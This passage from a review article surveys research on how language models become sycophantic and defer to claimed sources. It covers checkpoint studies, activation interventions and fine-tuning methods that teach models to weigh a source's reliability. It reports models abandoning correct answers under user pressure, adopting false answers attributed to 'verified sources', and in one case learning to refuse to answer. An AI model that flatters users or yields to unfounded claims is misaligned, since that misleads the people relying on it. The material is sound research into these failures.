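| Tülu 3 after its official preference training | 7.0% | 61.2% |

Preference training can therefore cause sycophancy, but it doesn't have to. It seems to teach a model how the two models that wrote the responses differ, including in ways that no single pair reveals. Training only on the preferred responses produced less than half of the increase. Only 11 pairs in the full dataset had a user correcting a fact, and removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs had little effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a follow-up with better detectors, could not find the cause in the data either.

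The right-hand column may explain why Yang and colleagues saw only a small rise for OLMo 3 at this stage. The simulated users in that study could suggest another answer when objecting, and OLMo 3 nearly always accepted such suggestions even before preference training.

### A planted first answer

Checkpoints are hard to compare because they differ in their first answers and in how confident they are in them. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, dealt with this by writing the model's first answer themselves. They tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 lineages. A lineage is the path from one pretrained model to one released model.

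In one of their 240 moral scenarios, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The prompt shows the assistant calling this wrong. The user then says that it was acceptable, questions the answer without naming an alternative, or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The researchers repeat the test with "acceptable" as the planted verdict. Their main measure is

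capitulation = flip rate after an opposing opinion − flip rate after a neutral remark

The neutral remark serves as a control because an unstable model changes its verdict even without pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B changed its verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. SycEval has no such control, so pretrained models' high scores on it may partly reflect instability.

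Most lineages began to capitulate before post-training, but at different points in training. In OLMo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction-like data entered the mix. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first available checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, capitulation stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Between the pretrained and released models, capitulation typically changed by 0.11, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

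These results agree with those of Yang and colleagues that sycophancy usually exists before preference training, which does not consistently increase it. But an average can stay the same while the model starts giving way on different questions. Huang and Cai therefore measured how much pressure changed each answer, and asked how well an earlier checkpoint predicted this pattern in the released model:

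predictive value = 1 − E(unpressured answers and effects of pressure) / E(unpressured answers)

E is the squared prediction error on questions not used for fitting. The value is 0 if adding the effects of pressure on the earlier checkpoint doesn't improve predictions based on its unpressured answers, and 1 if adding them removes all the remaining error.

For pretrained models, the median value was 0.03 and the highest was 0.31. In the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 lineages, it ranged from 0.39 to 0.89 after supervised fine-tuning and was typically above 0.8 after preference training. A checkpoint close to the end of training should resemble the released model, so it is also useful to compare the released model with "siblings", which share its pretrained model but not its later training. Tülu 3 8B's own preference-training checkpoint scored 0.85, while a sibling scored 0.19. Hermes 3 and Meta's own chat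 model both started from Llama 3.1 8B, but on the peanut scenario an opposing opinion raised the flip rate from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 and only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model.

So preference training may barely change the average but strongly affect which questions a model gives way on. The averages reported by Yang and colleagues cannot show this. But the pattern sometimes persists. In five versions of OLMo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the pretrained model scored between 0.33 and 0.94.

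Huang and Cai listed the 20% of questions where pressure had the most effect. For Tülu 3 70B, 90% of the questions on the list from its own preference-training checkpoint were also on the released model's list, compared with 50% for a sibling model's list and 20% expected by chance. A developer who changed the pretraining data to reduce sycophancy would still need to test the released model, since later training could move the problem to other questions.

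### Claims in a prompt and objections in conversation

Yao and colleagues come closest to finding the origin of source deference. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, adding a sentence to a multiple-choice question that attributed an answer to the user, a professor or a stranger. They separate how much the sentence influences the model from how firmly the model held its answer:

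lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push from the suggestion is at least as large as the original answer's lead. For example, a pretrained model with a lead of 2 and a push of 3 would switch. If post-training raised the lead to 8 and the push to 4, the model would keep its answer even though the suggestion influenced it more. Post-training increased the models' leads by a factor of 2 to 20, while accuracy changed much less. Released models often switched less than their pretrained versions because their leads were larger, not because they gave suggestions less weight.

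A professor's suggestion already influenced every pretrained model more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The researchers made ten such comparisons between suggestions, across lineages and datasets, and in 196 of 200 cases the same suggestion had more influence on the released model as on its pretrained version. In pretrained models, a professor's endorsement raised the log-odds of an answer by only about one unit more than merely mentioning the answer did, and one unit multiplies the odds by 2.7. Post-training increased this difference to between two and four units in three lineages and left it roughly unchanged in the Llama lineages.

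Models therefore seem to learn a basic ranking of sources in pretraining, and labels on pretraining documents might sharpen it. Post-training then affects how strongly they act on it. But the ranking is far from the Bayesian standard, since even a stranger described as nearly always wrong made the suggested answer more likely. The descriptions also state the speaker's expertise or record, so the results do not show that pretrained models can tell reliable newspapers from unreliable ones.

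The result was different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model gave up its answers more often than the pretrained models did at the same level of confidence, and this difference was already present after supervised fine-tuning. When the user named another answer, post-trained models switched on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence appeared before the question.

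Huang and Cai found more capitulation in pretrained models, but their questions had only two verdicts, so any objection implied the other. Yao and colleagues also found more capitulation in their pretrained models on a dataset with two options.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion about pretraining. Four of their five pretrained models rarely followed misleading cues, and OLMo 2 abandoned 5.3% of its correct answers before supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% after it. But only one of the seven cues was a suggested answer. The others included irrelevant facts and worked examples with wrong answers. The suggested answer was the only cue that left a clear trace in the pretrained models' activations, which fits the finding that pretraining teaches a model to notice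 endorsements.

### Verified sources and expert users

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) directly compared source deference and sycophancy in eight finished models. They added a note to trivia questions saying that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In seven models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of answers that had been correct without it, but in Gemini 3.1 Pro it overturned only 0.6%. More authoritative wording generally had more effect, so the models were not just copying any answer the prompt mentioned.

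On a matched set of questions, the researchers instead attributed the wrong answer to a user who claimed to be an expert. The table shows the change in the share of wrong answers, in percentage points, for five of the models:

| Model | Verified source | Expert user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
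| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 ignored the user but often followed the source. The source and the user had more similar effects on Qwen3.5 and the two OLMo models.

Deferring to a verified source can be reasonable if the source is more likely to be right than the model. But the note gave no evidence that any source had checked the answer, and anyone can write "verified" on a web page.

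### Removing a direction from the activations

The researchers then tested whether the two behaviours depend on the same internal signal. They averaged a model's activations on prompts with a source's endorsement and subtracted the average on neutral prompts. The difference is a "source direction". They found a "user direction" in the same way. To remove a direction v, scaled to length 1, from an activation h, they computed

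h′ = h − (h · v) v

This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The next table shows how much each removal changed agreement with wrong answers, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with a source | Agreement with a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
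| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In all three models, each removal had more effect on the behaviour it was designed for than on the other. The difference is clearest in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS. In OLMo 3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did.

Unlike a probe, an intervention like this can show that a signal affects the model's answers. The results also show that the two behaviours do not depend entirely on one shared signal, because if they did, a removal that nearly eliminated one would nearly eliminate the other. But the results don't show that the model has two separate mechanisms, because the source and user directions were almost parallel (cosine similarity 0.90 to 0.99). Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly represent that someone has endorsed an answer.

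The two prompts also differed in wording, so the directions might reflect more than who was speaking. In a separate test that supports their interpretation, the researchers shifted activations from the pattern for a source towards the pattern for a user without changing the prompt, which removed 55% to 61% of the difference in agreement. The methods did not work in every model. In OLMo 2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona reduced source deference as much as removing the source direction did, and in Gemma 4 the direction the researchers found had little effect on behaviour.

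The researchers studied only finished models, so the intervention cannot show when the signals arose in training. It also cannot show that removing the signals made the models more discerning, because the researchers did not test whether the altered models still accepted correct information from sources. The removal may only have made the models ignore endorsements.

### Low sycophancy scores and trust in documents

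A low sycophancy score is weak evidence that a model will doubt false documents. Three models in Kumar and Chopra's study were almost unaffected by an expert user, but two of them often adopted a wrong answer from a "verified source", and only Gemini resisted both. The result can also depend on how the user objects. The OLMo 3 model trained on swapped pairs gave up 0.6% of its answers when a user only objected and 81.7% when the user named a wrong answer.

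Sycophancy tests also tend to use questions the model can already answer, so a model can score well by sticking to its answers. That habit offers little protection when a document describes something the model knows nothing about, as when o3 repeated claims from 4chan that it had no other source to check against.

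## Training a model to act on a source's reliability

Developers can directly train a model to weigh sources instead of relying on pretraining. Most of the methods below are forms of fine-tuning, and all concern how a model treats claims in its prompt. They provide little evidence on whether labels or data order in pretraining would have the same effect.

### Why training against sycophancy can leave discernment unchanged

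Yang and Yeung want a model to keep its answer under social pressure alone, change it when a reliable source contradicts it, and keep it when an unreliable source does. They argue that training against sycophancy usually covers only the first two cases. In the preference pairs for this training, the better response keeps the answer when the user merely insists and changes it when the user offers testimony. The labels don't depend on the source's reliability, so a model that follows all testimony can score as well in training as one that follows only reliable testimony.

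They trained Qwen2.5 7B on such pairs and varied the weight on the examples of updating. In their test, the uninformative source is right half the time on a question with two possible answers.

| Weight on updating | Updates on a reliable source | Rejects an uninformative source | Keeps its answer under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
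| 1 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Untrained model | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Untrained model, told the rule in its prompt | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

As updating on the reliable source rises from 0.00 to 0.97, rejection of the uninformative source falls from 0.85 to 0.00. The untrained model separates the two sources better than any trained model, with a d′ of about 0.5. The trained models' d′ never exceeds 0.3 where it can be calculated from the rates, and it falls below zero at weights of 0.5 and 1. These values are approximate because unreadable answers count as wrong.

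The argument about labels shows that the training does not determine how a model treats unreliable sources. It does not predict this damage, because a model could in principle have kept the discernment it started with. Qwen's loss of discernment is an experimental result from one model, averaged over two runs, and Yang and Yeung do not present it as a theorem.

A similar trade-off appears in ordinary debates. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models argue about trivia questions and turned the arguments into preference pairs. They then trained models only to resist wrong answers, only to accept right ones, or to do both in equal measure. The table shows accuracy when a debate partner challenges the model's answer:

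| Model and training | The model was right, the partner wrong | The model was wrong, the partner right |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral 7B, resisting only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| Mistral 7B, balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training Mistral only to resist raised its score by about 39 points in one column and lowered it by 43 in the other. In some runs, Llama 70B learned to refuse to answer. Yet on a separate test that contained only misinformation, the Llama trained to resist looked best. It adopted false claims 15% of the time, compared with 23% after balanced training and 61% before training.

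Balanced training made the model better at choosing between answers, but didn't teach it to judge sources. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 96% of the trained Llama 8B's decisions to switch answers or keep its own, and the only significant predictors were the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the partner sounded made no significant difference. The training labels depended on which answer was true, so the model learned to compare answers. Teaching it to compare sources would require labels that depend on the source.

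### Preference pairs that depend on reliability

Yang and Yeung built training data with that property. Each problem contains clues whose accuracy is stated, and together they determine the confidence, p, that the model should have in its answer. A source then asserts the opposite answer and claims to be right with probability r. The preferred response changes the answer only if r is greater than p.

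Suppose one clue is right 90% of the time and points to answer A, while another is right 80% of the time and points to B. The odds on A are 9 × 1/4 = 2.25 to 1, so p is 69%. A source now says that the answer is B:

- If r = 0.6, the odds on A fall to 2.25 × 0.4/0.6 = 1.5 to 1. A is still 60% likely, so the model should keep it.
- If r = 0.9, the odds on A fall to 2.25 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.25 to 1. A is now only 20% likely, so the model should switch to B.

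The clues and the source's claim are identical in the two cases, so the model must use r to respond correctly to both. Memorising one cut-off for r would not work, because p varies from about 0.6 to 0.9 across the problems.

The value of p is the confidence that the clues justify, which may differ from the model's own confidence. The experiment is therefore more a test of whether a model can combine numbers in its prompt than of whether it can estimate its own confidence.

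Untrained models are bad at using such numbers. Guo and colleagues found that a source with a stated accuracy of 1% moved two small models more than one with a stated accuracy of 5%. On Yang and Yeung's problems, Qwen made these shares of decisions correctly:

| Training | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| None, with the rule stated in the prompt | 72% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the correct responses | 50% |
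| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 84% |
| A second preference method, called IPO | 86% |

In the original test, the model trained with DPO always updated on clearly reliable sources and rejected uninformative ones, so it no longer showed the earlier trade-off. It held its answer under bare pressure about 74% of the time. Training also worked when the examples of reliable and uninformative sources came from different problems, and 80% of the model's decisions were correct. Training the model to imitate the correct responses failed, even though DPO used the same responses as its preferred ones. Yang and Yeung conclude that the model has to learn from the contrast between a right and a wrong response, but they do not explain why imitation does so much worse.

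The trained model's threshold for switching rose with p, but not by enough. At p = 0.6 the model switched only if the source's reliability was above about 0.75, and at p = 0.9 only if it was above about 0.89. Yang and Yeung describe the threshold as roughly 0.1 too high, but these two figures suggest that it was too high when the model should have been unsure and about right when it should have been confident.

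The skill transferred to some new cases. Accuracy was 81% when the source gave its reliability as a percentage instead of a decimal, but 43% when it used a phrase like "correct on about 3 of 4 comparable cases". Accuracy was 66% on values of r absent from training, which fall between the training values and so often lie close to the threshold. The same method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 60% to an average of 87% across three runs, one of which reached only 74%.

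Training also made Qwen give more weight to accuracy than to prestige. It kept its answer 85% of the time when a "senior expert" with an audited accuracy of 50% disagreed, up from 44% before training. It was less likely to follow an anonymous commenter with an audited accuracy of 90%, which again suggests a bias towards keeping its answer.

### Stated reliability and track records

A source can lie about its own reliability. Yang and Yeung tested this by giving the model an independent audit of a source, followed by the source's own conflicting figure. The trained model followed the audit in 25% of cases and the untrained model in 46%, so training had made the model easier to fool with a false claim of accuracy. When the audit came last, the trained model followed it 56% of the time but hardly responded to the size of the numbers. They expect that teaching the model to resist false claims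 would take training examples in which audits and claims conflict.

A track record is harder to fake. Zhou, Song and colleagues (*Epistemic Context Learning*, 2026) gave small models five earlier questions, each with answers from two other AI agents, called peers. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The model then received a new question with both peers' answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for answering correctly.

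To check whether the model had learned to use the record, the researchers swapped the peers' behaviour at test time, so that the peer with the perfect record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. But when the peers showed their reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. It had learned to judge the current answers and mostly ignored who gave them. As with the debates, the reward depended on the right answer, which the model could find without assessing the source.

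Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task into two steps. In one step, the model sees only the record and earns a reward for naming the more reliable peer. In the other, it sees its own summary of the record, the new question and the peers' answers. This raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 73.0% to 81.1% when the peers gave only answers, and from 86.5% to 100% when they also gave their reasoning. Adding the same reward without splitting the task lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2% when the peers gave only answers, because the model worked out which peer was reliable from the current answers instead of the record.

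The method also helped on harder tests with four peers, three of which gave deliberately misleading answers. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 4B scored 67.5%, compared with 47.5% for a version that never saw the record. Qwen3 8B scored 50%, compared with 45%, but the test had only 40 questions, so that gain amounts to two questions.

With the two-step method, swapping the peers did reduce accuracy, by more than 40% for Gemini 3 Flash. The drop confirms that the peers' records were affecting the model's answers. It also shows how a peer could exploit the method by building a good record and then lying, a risk Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

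A model should also trust a source less than its perfect score suggests if the record is short. If every level of accuracy was equally likely beforehand, a source with five right answers out of five has an expected accuracy of (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%. On a question with two possible answers, a model that disagrees with this source should switch to the source's answer if it is 80% confident in its own, but not if it is 90% confident. The experiments do not test whether models scale their trust this way, because one peer was always right and the model only had to name that peer to earn the reward.

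### Sound inference and prejudice

Preference training can give a source a reputation even if nobody intends it to. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to choose the product that better met a shopper's request. They removed the real shop names and attached invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis. One shop in each pair was the target, and its name went on the better product in 50%, 80% or 20% of 5,000 training pairs. The models then chose between products that met the request equally well. The researchers repeated the experiment with Amazon as the target and eBay, Etsy or AliExpress as its rival:

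| Share of training pairs in which the target had the better product | Choices of the invented target | Choices of Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| No training | About 50% | 53.7% to 62.7% |
| 50% | About 50% | 49.7% to 51.9% |
| 80% | 70.1% to 75.1% | 78.0% to 82.5% |
| 20% | 24.5% to 28.5% | 17.7% to 25.3% |

The labels depended only on the products, but the models still learned to favour or avoid a shop because its name helped to predict the label. Models in the random-tag experiments similarly learned which tag agreed with other documents.

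Using such a record can be sound inference. If a shop had the better product in 80% of past comparisons and a new pair resembles them, the odds that its product is better are 4 to 1 before the model reads anything about the products. If the descriptions then favour the other shop's product, and the model reads such descriptions correctly 95% of the time, they are evidence of 19 to 1 for that product. Combined with the shop's record, this gives odds of 19 to 4, or a probability of 83%, that the other product is better. If the model read descriptions correctly only 60% of the time, the evidence would be only 1.5 to 1, and the model should choose the product from the shop with the better record.

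The preference becomes prejudice when it outweighs better evidence about the product itself, or when the shop's record reflects how someone assembled the training data rather than how good the shop is. When the descriptions show that both products meet every requirement, the record adds no information about those requirements, so favouring one shop is an arbitrary way to break a tie. This may not harm the shopper, but it takes sales from the other shop.

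Song and colleagues found strong signs of prejudice in 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared pairs of results in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted only the cases where the model selected just one of the two. When the worse item came from a source the model preferred and the better one from a source it avoided, the model typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sources reversed, the figure was 2%.

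Some of these preferences may still be justified. The models tended to prefer sources whose items met requests well, and the listed requirements leave out things a shopper might care about, such as how easy a product is to return.

Models also rely on the source when information is missing. When a listing gave no price, some models reasoned that a preferred shop was usually cheap, which is a fair guess if the shop is cheap. When Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both products, Tülu 3 8B's choices of the preferred shop fell from 87.6% to 59.3%, so assumptions about price seem to explain most of its preference. Qwen3.5 27B's fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%, so its preference must have had some other basis. Telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with price changed their choices by at most 1.3 percentage points.

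Balanced training data would remove a preference whether or not it was justified. That suits a developer who wants a model to compare products fairly when it has full descriptions, but it would be a mistake for a model that has to judge news reports it cannot check, because the outlet's record may be the best evidence available.

### Credibility labels in the prompt

Another approach is to train the model to follow someone else's assessment of the documents. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, called this credibility-aware generation. They marked retrieved documents as having high, medium or low credibility and fine-tuned models on about 15,000 examples. For each example, GPT-3.5 had written an explanation that used the labels to justify the known correct answer.

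The training labels reflected only how well a document matched the question. At test time the labels also took account of its age and source:

credibility = min(relevance after a deduction for age, reliability of the source)

One test had four-choice questions about recent news, with three fake articles for every genuine one. The fake articles always had the label "low". Llama 2 7B gave these shares of correct answers:

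| Fine-tuning | No labels in the prompt | Labels in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| On the same questions, without labels or explanations | 32.9% | 38.3% |
| On questions with labels and explanations | Not tested | 44.2% |

The labels barely helped the original model. The full method doubled its score, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about three quarters of that gain. Labels and explanations mattered more on a test that required combining facts from several documents, where they raised the score from 33.4% to 57.8%. Pan and colleagues say that even advanced models made limited use of the labels without training, but on the news test the labels alone raised ChatGPT's score from 23.1% to 40.8%.

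The method teaches a model to follow credibility labels but not to judge a source's credibility itself. The quality of the model's answers therefore depends on the accuracy of the labels, a weakness the method shares with training on stated reliability. Pan and colleagues recognise that assessing credibility is a separate problem that still needs work.

More recent systems also keep the assessment outside the model that answers. In *ReliableRAG* (2026), an evaluator gives each document a credibility score from 0 to 10, and these scores guide the reasoning chains used to produce the answer. The paper tests both the evaluator's scores and an ideal version that gives every Wikipedia document 10 and every planted falsehood 1. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the assessment earlier, multiplying a document's search ranking by a reliability term so that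 an unreliable page is less likely to reach the model. This could protect users without making the model better at judging sources.

### Steadiness and openness to correction

Some training methods teach a model to give the same answer when its context changes. Whether this improves its judgement depends on whether the change contains any evidence. Schuster and colleagues used the approach to stop repetition from overriding a model's preference between sources. They trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, the student, to match the original model, the teacher:

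loss = 0.2 · KL(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 · KL(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

KL is again the distance between the two models' answer probabilities. The first term preserves the original preferences between sources, and the second makes the student answer as if nobody had repeated the claim. Training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media. The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 78% when the two test sources conflicted. The preference for government over social media rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

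Ignoring repetition is sound because a second copy of a table adds no evidence. But the student also learns the teacher's ranking of sources, including any faults. Schuster and colleagues point out that no single ranking is right in every context, since special interests can capture institutions and an individual is sometimes more credible than an official body.

Structure-aware training applies the idea to newly learned facts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When invented peers all gave the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. The researchers then turned to Qwen2.5 32B and taught it 100 facts it did not know, in three ways. Two were ordinary fine-tuning, one on paraphrased questions and the other on questions with supporting evidence.

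Structure-aware training starts from the model trained on paraphrases and makes two copies. The teacher sees only the question. The student sees the same question after a passage of text, which is either about related facts or an unrelated web page. Training minimises

loss = KL(teacher's answer to the question, student's answer to the passage and question)

| Training | Accuracy with no misleading text | With misleading peers | With misleading sources |
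|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased questions | 92.4% | 20.1% | 41.6% |
| Questions with supporting evidence | 85.4% | 31.0% | 35.7% |
| Structure-aware training | 93.0% | 58.1% | 63.0% |

The new facts became much more stable, with little change in the model's general abilities. But every passage in the stress tests was misleading, so a model that ignored its context would have done well. The training also rewards ignoring the context, because the teacher's answer stays the same whatever passage the student reads. None of the training passages was meant to correct the model, so the student never learned when to accept a correction. Yang and Yeung identified the same problem in training against sycophancy. Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to protect false beliefs from corrective evidence.

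Their results therefore don't show whether the extra resistance also makes the model harder to correct when it is wrong. A direct test would be to teach the model false facts as well as true ones, then show it passages from strong and weak sources that contradict both. If the model resisted correction of the false facts just as much, the training would have made it less credulous but no better at judging what to believe.
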